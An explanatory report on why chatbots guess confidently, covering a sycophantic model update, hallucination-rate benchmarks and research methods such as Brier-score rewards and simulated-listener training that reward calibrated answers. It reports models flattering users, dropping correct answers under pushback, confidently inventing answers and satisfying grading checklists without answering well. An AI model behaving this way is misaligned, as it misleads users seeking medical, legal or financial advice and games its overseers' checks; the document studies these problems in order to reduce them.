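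User preference also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

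Choosing model versions by how much users like them has much the same effect as choosing answers by their reward. A developer could remove user ratings from training and still select for what users like, if it keeps releasing the version they like best in trials.

The episode suggests that user ratings can change a deployed chatbot's behaviour, but OpenAI's account doesn't report whether the model became more confident as well as more flattering. A chatbot can be both when it firmly endorses a user's mistaken idea, but it can also be agreeable without being confident, by abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user questions it.

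### Guessing by current chatbots

Recent figures from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measure how often deployed models guess on factual questions in fields that include health, law and business. The test's page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate would be 0% for a model that always admitted ignorance and 100% for one that always guessed wrongly instead.

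The table shows rates from October and November 2026. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and apply to the models' maximum effort setting.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

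The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. On those, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and held back the rest of the time. The rate doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model can achieve one by refusing most questions. The test's net score accounts for this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's previous model, answered 68% correctly at maximum effort, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong.

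Excluding partial answers, Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it attempted, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. Fable got more questions right overall, so someone able to check each answer might reasonably prefer it. But most people with a medical or legal question can't check the answers, and they would be safer with Carbon on questions like these. On a question that only Fable attempted, raters comparing the two might well prefer Fable's answer even when it was wrong.

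The rate can change considerably between models from the same company. On an earlier version of the test, it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate was 59%, but this may not mean that the problem has grown, because Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy. Google also seems to have gained from reducing guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

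These differences count against the claim that RLHF inevitably makes models invent answers confidently. If Google trains on human preferences, as large developers generally do, then models trained this way can still admit ignorance. But the scores can't show how much of the remaining guessing is due to raters, because the companies may differ in how they reward correct answers, how heavily they penalise wrong ones or what they tell raters to look for.

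The test also records whether a model attempted an answer, which is little evidence of how certain the answer sounded. A model with a low rate could still answer the ibuprofen question with an unqualified "yes", because it may know that ibuprofen is safe for most people and leave out the exception that applies to this person.

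## Ways to reward calibrated answers, and how raters receive them

The wide gap between Google's and OpenAI's hallucination rates suggests that developers can reduce confident guessing. They can change how raters judge answers, or how training turns those judgments into a reward. Either change may fail if people dislike the answers it produces, because developers also choose between model versions based on how much users like them.

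### Changing the rating

The most developed approach for professional questions is to score answers against criteria written by professionals, as HealthBench does. These criteria can reward caution directly, and HealthBench's physicians disagreed less about caution than about any other subject.

Physicians would need a great deal of time to write criteria for the thousands of questions used in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method that needs less of their time, in which language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question from a reference answer. Each criterion is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the total score becomes the reward for training a smaller model. These criteria may be worse than those physicians write. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which describes another method for training on medical questions, cites evidence of a persistent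 gap between expert-written and model-written criteria.

A model can also learn to satisfy a checklist without answering well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes replacing long lists of "mentions X" items with two to five broader criteria that describe what a good answer achieves. A language model writes the broader criteria. Because some of the original items may be redundant, incompatible or wrong, it resolves contradictions using criteria that experts have reviewed.

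Even a sound criterion fails if the judge misapplies it. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a model judge gives a high mark for information that isn't in the answer. Judges sometimes still gave the credit after the researchers removed the required information from an answer. For instance, a judge might credit an answer with covering drug safety merely because it gives a dose and says to take the tablets with food. Correcting one such mark can change whether training makes an answer more or less likely. On medical tasks, combining explicit checks for the required information with criteria that adapt during training gave better results than training on fixed criteria.

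Human raters would also benefit from a reference answer to check against. In the EMBER test, hedges barely affected people who had one, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed many errors even though they could search the web. Developers would therefore probably need to show raters the reference beside the answer and pay them for the time to read it. Neither study trained a model on its ratings, so the benefit for training is an inference.

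Separate scores for accuracy and style are less useful if the same person gives both, because raters' overall impressions seem to affect every score. It would make more sense for a pharmacist to score the accuracy of the ibuprofen answers and a patient to score their clarity. The developer could then decide how much each score counts. An expert would also notice more errors, so hedging would improve an answer's score more often. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect.

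The last option is to correct votes after raters have cast them. Movva and colleagues made a reward model safer by reversing votes against refusals, and developers could do the same where a confident wrong answer had beaten a cautious right one. Removing a slight bias takes few reversals. In the invented 57-to-43 vote on ibuprofen, reversing seven of A's votes would remove its lead. Developers would still need to know which answers are wrong, because reversing votes at random would remove the preference for confidence even where confidence was justified.

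### Adding a Brier score to the reward

A developer with an answer key can bypass raters' taste altogether. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence along with each answer and rewarded it for both. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), comes from MIT, and they presented it at a conference in 2026. It uses this formula:

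reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score. Two wrong answers would earn the following:

- At 90% confidence: 0 − 0.9² = −0.81
- At 50% confidence: 0 − 0.5² = −0.25

A right answer gets a reward of 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%, so a model that expresses doubt about everything also loses reward. The Brier-based scheme that produced well-calibrated models in Tan and colleagues' comparison uses the same reward.

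The formula rewards accurate confidence without discouraging right answers. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The penalty, (q − p)², is zero only when the stated confidence equals p. Because p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would avoid the penalty, but its reward would be 0.

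Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, can favor wrong answers. With that penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence would score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0.

RLCR does not teach a model to refuse to answer when it is unsure. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model states 10% confidence, it earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than a refusal would. The method discourages misstated confidence more than guessing, so a developer would still have to decide when to show a patient an answer with 10% confidence.

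Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and 50% is no better than guessing.

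| | Before training | Trained for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Ranking score, similar questions | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Accuracy, other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Ranking score, other sets | 54% | 50% | 68% |

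According to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, ordinary training for correctness made models worse at estimating their own uncertainty. On questions similar to those used in training, however, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model became more accurate rather than more realistic in its confidence. Calibration did worsen on the other test sets. After ordinary training, the model's average Brier score was 0.37, the same as its error rate, as it would be if the model stated 100% confidence every time.

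The MIT article suggests medicine, law and finance as uses for RLCR, but the tests included no set of questions from those professions. The results on unfamiliar questions are a better guide to what a patient could expect, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy there was still 21 points. A developer could train on medical exam questions, but advice on ibuprofen and lisinopril is harder to mark because it can be partly right, or right for one patient and wrong for another. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) develops the approach further, keeping the Brier score and also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

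Models still have to put a calibrated percentage into words, and they use hedges inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated how confident 13 models were when they used phrases such as "I think". They measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated a claim when it answered the same question many times. The confidence behind a phrase on one task predicted the confidence behind it on new questions of the same kind with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, and on a different kind of task with an average error of 0.12 to 0.29. A reader who had learned what a chatbot's "probably" meant in one subject could therefore misread it in another. Having models add hedges brought limited and inconsistent improvements, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026).

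### Training with a simulated listener

Another method trains on how an answer sounds to someone who doesn't know the subject. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *LACIE*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, had a language model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model played the listener and decided whether to accept each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew and deleted the actual answer from the text, so that it had to rely on tone, detail and stated confidence. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

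1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Pairs of answers ranked in this way became the preference data for direct preference optimisation, a familiar training method, so only the source of the preferences had changed. A human rater who believes a confident mistake votes for it, but this ranking puts it last. Oddly, an unconvincing wrong answer also ranks above an unconvincing right one. Even so, the trained models were generally about as accurate as before on the questions they attempted.

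Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared the original and trained models by having five people accept or reject trivia answers that supposedly came from a teammate. After excluding questions whose answers the participants knew, 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one remained. Participants accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, down from 32 for the original, and 30 right answers, down from 31. Based on the published figures, they accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers and 41% of the trained model's. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study had only five participants and one small model.

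The trained model, Mistral-7B, hedged more when it was wrong. It also began to respond that it didn't know the answer, although no training example contained such a response. In the automated tests, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from about 1% to 25%. It also sounded surer when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers acknowledge that this tone might seem rude.

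On a test of common misconceptions, the trained model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Training it only to prefer correct answers, without a listener, raised truthfulness to 0.39 and lowered informativeness to 0.97. Lay raters, who tend to like answers that look complete, might notice the lost information more readily than the gain in truthfulness.

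### When raters judge the hedging

Two research projects asked people to compare answers that expressed uncertainty in different ways. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changed only the instructions given to models. The new instructions described the model as highly aware of its own confidence and gave examples of hedges. The aim was to make answers faithful, meaning that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, which the researchers estimated from repeated answers. A faithful answer can still be wrong, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20 should sound certain by this measure.

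Human raters preferred the answers produced with these instructions 83% of the time. The competing answers came from models that already had a simple instruction to express uncertainty, although the paper's abstract calls them the models' "original generations". The raters were told to pick the version that expressed uncertainty in a more helpful, informative and reliable way, and not to let correctness or length affect their choice.

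*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a two-stage method. In the first stage, a model was trained to give a confidence score for each sentence, and it received a higher reward when the score matched its internal confidence. It also predicted how closely its scores would match, a measure called faithfulness. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, training gave more weight to those for which this prediction was accurate. In the second stage, another model turned the scores into hedges suited to the reader. After both stages, the faithfulness of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten sets of questions.

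Raters preferred the resulting answers to those of an earlier method 98% of the time for variety of wording and for naturalness, 96% for suitability to the context and 95% for helpfulness. The earlier method also trained models to express uncertainty, but its answers repeated the same phrases and sentence structures. For one set of questions, raters imagined a consultant advising clients on sensitive topics, where overconfidence could have serious consequences. This was closer to professional advice, but the questions came from a general test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions. Raters were again told to ignore correctness and length.

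These win rates show that people who are looking for good hedging can recognise it and agree about it. Neither comparison included an ordinary confident answer, so they don't show whether a well-hedged answer would beat one. Ordinary raters also have no instructions to look for uncertainty, so a person choosing between the two ibuprofen answers on LMArena may pick the more definite one.

### Hedging only the wrong answers

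Whether hedges reduce people's trust in a chatbot depends largely on which answers contain them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in September with 210 people in the UK. The participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 tried to pick it from a set of 24. They then said what they would do next, such as accept the choice or ask for an explanation. GPT-4.1 was right only about 36% of the time.

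Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the AI's messages included a precise description of the piece it had picked. Two others added hedges to these descriptions. In the first, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones. In the second, they hedged the choices where GPT-4.1's estimates of which piece the person meant were most uncertain.

| What participants saw | Wrong choices accepted | Right choices accepted |
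|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Message with a description | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Description, hedges on wrong choices only | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 30.1% | 64.8% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong and right choices equally often. The descriptions helped because participants could compare them with what the person had asked for. Participants accepted 59% of the wrong choices that the researchers hedged when they saw only a description, and 34% when they also saw the hedge. Acceptance of right choices fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Accurate hedges therefore helped people reject wrong choices with little loss of right ones, and people did about as well with them as when they could see the board.

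The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no chatbot could do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, it flagged 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones, barely better than flagging at random when nearly two thirds of the choices are wrong. Acceptance of the flagged wrong choices fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. Acceptance of the flagged right choices fell from 87% to 49%, though the researchers did not test this drop statistically. Overall, these hedges brought no significant improvement over the description alone.

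The model performed unusually badly on the choices in this experiment, where its uncertainty did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, so a more informative measure of uncertainty might have helped. Calibration alone would not guarantee that. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a person still can't tell which answers to trust. RLCR's ranking score of 68% on unfamiliar questions suggests that training can make uncertainty more informative, though many mistakes remain.

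Placing hedges accurately also becomes harder as models improve. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a hedge lowers the share of answers people follow from 80% to 40%. If the model hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, people will follow about 3 fewer wrong answers and 11 fewer right ones. If it hedges only 3% of its right answers, they will follow about 1 fewer right answer. Hedging 30% of right answers might still be worthwhile for drug interactions, since an unnecessary call to a pharmacist does much less harm than kidney damage. For a question about how much to drink after surgery, it might only cause needless worry.

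### Trials on professional advice

The puzzle experiment recorded what people said they would do rather than which of two answers they preferred, and they lost nothing by making a mistake. The RLCR, LACIE and faithfulness studies mostly used general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Kim and colleagues tested hedges on medical questions, but added them to right and wrong answers alike. The law and finance studies by Schneiders and colleagues and Kapadia and colleagues compared whole answers or styles without varying how well an answer's caution matched its chance of being wrong.

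A more informative trial would give lay people real medical, legal or financial questions and two answers from a current model, one in its usual style and one hedged according to the model's own confidence. Professionals would check both answers for accuracy. Some participants would vote without seeing the professionals' verdicts, as raters usually do, and others after seeing them. If the hedged answers won only in the second group, developers would have reason to pay for checking before collecting votes.

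A second trial would have to measure what people do. For the ibuprofen question, it could count how many people taking lisinopril contacted a pharmacist, and how many of those who could safely take ibuprofen went without it. For the fence question, it could record whether homeowners checked the planning rules before they gave up the metal design. For an investment question, it could track what people did with a small sum of their own money.
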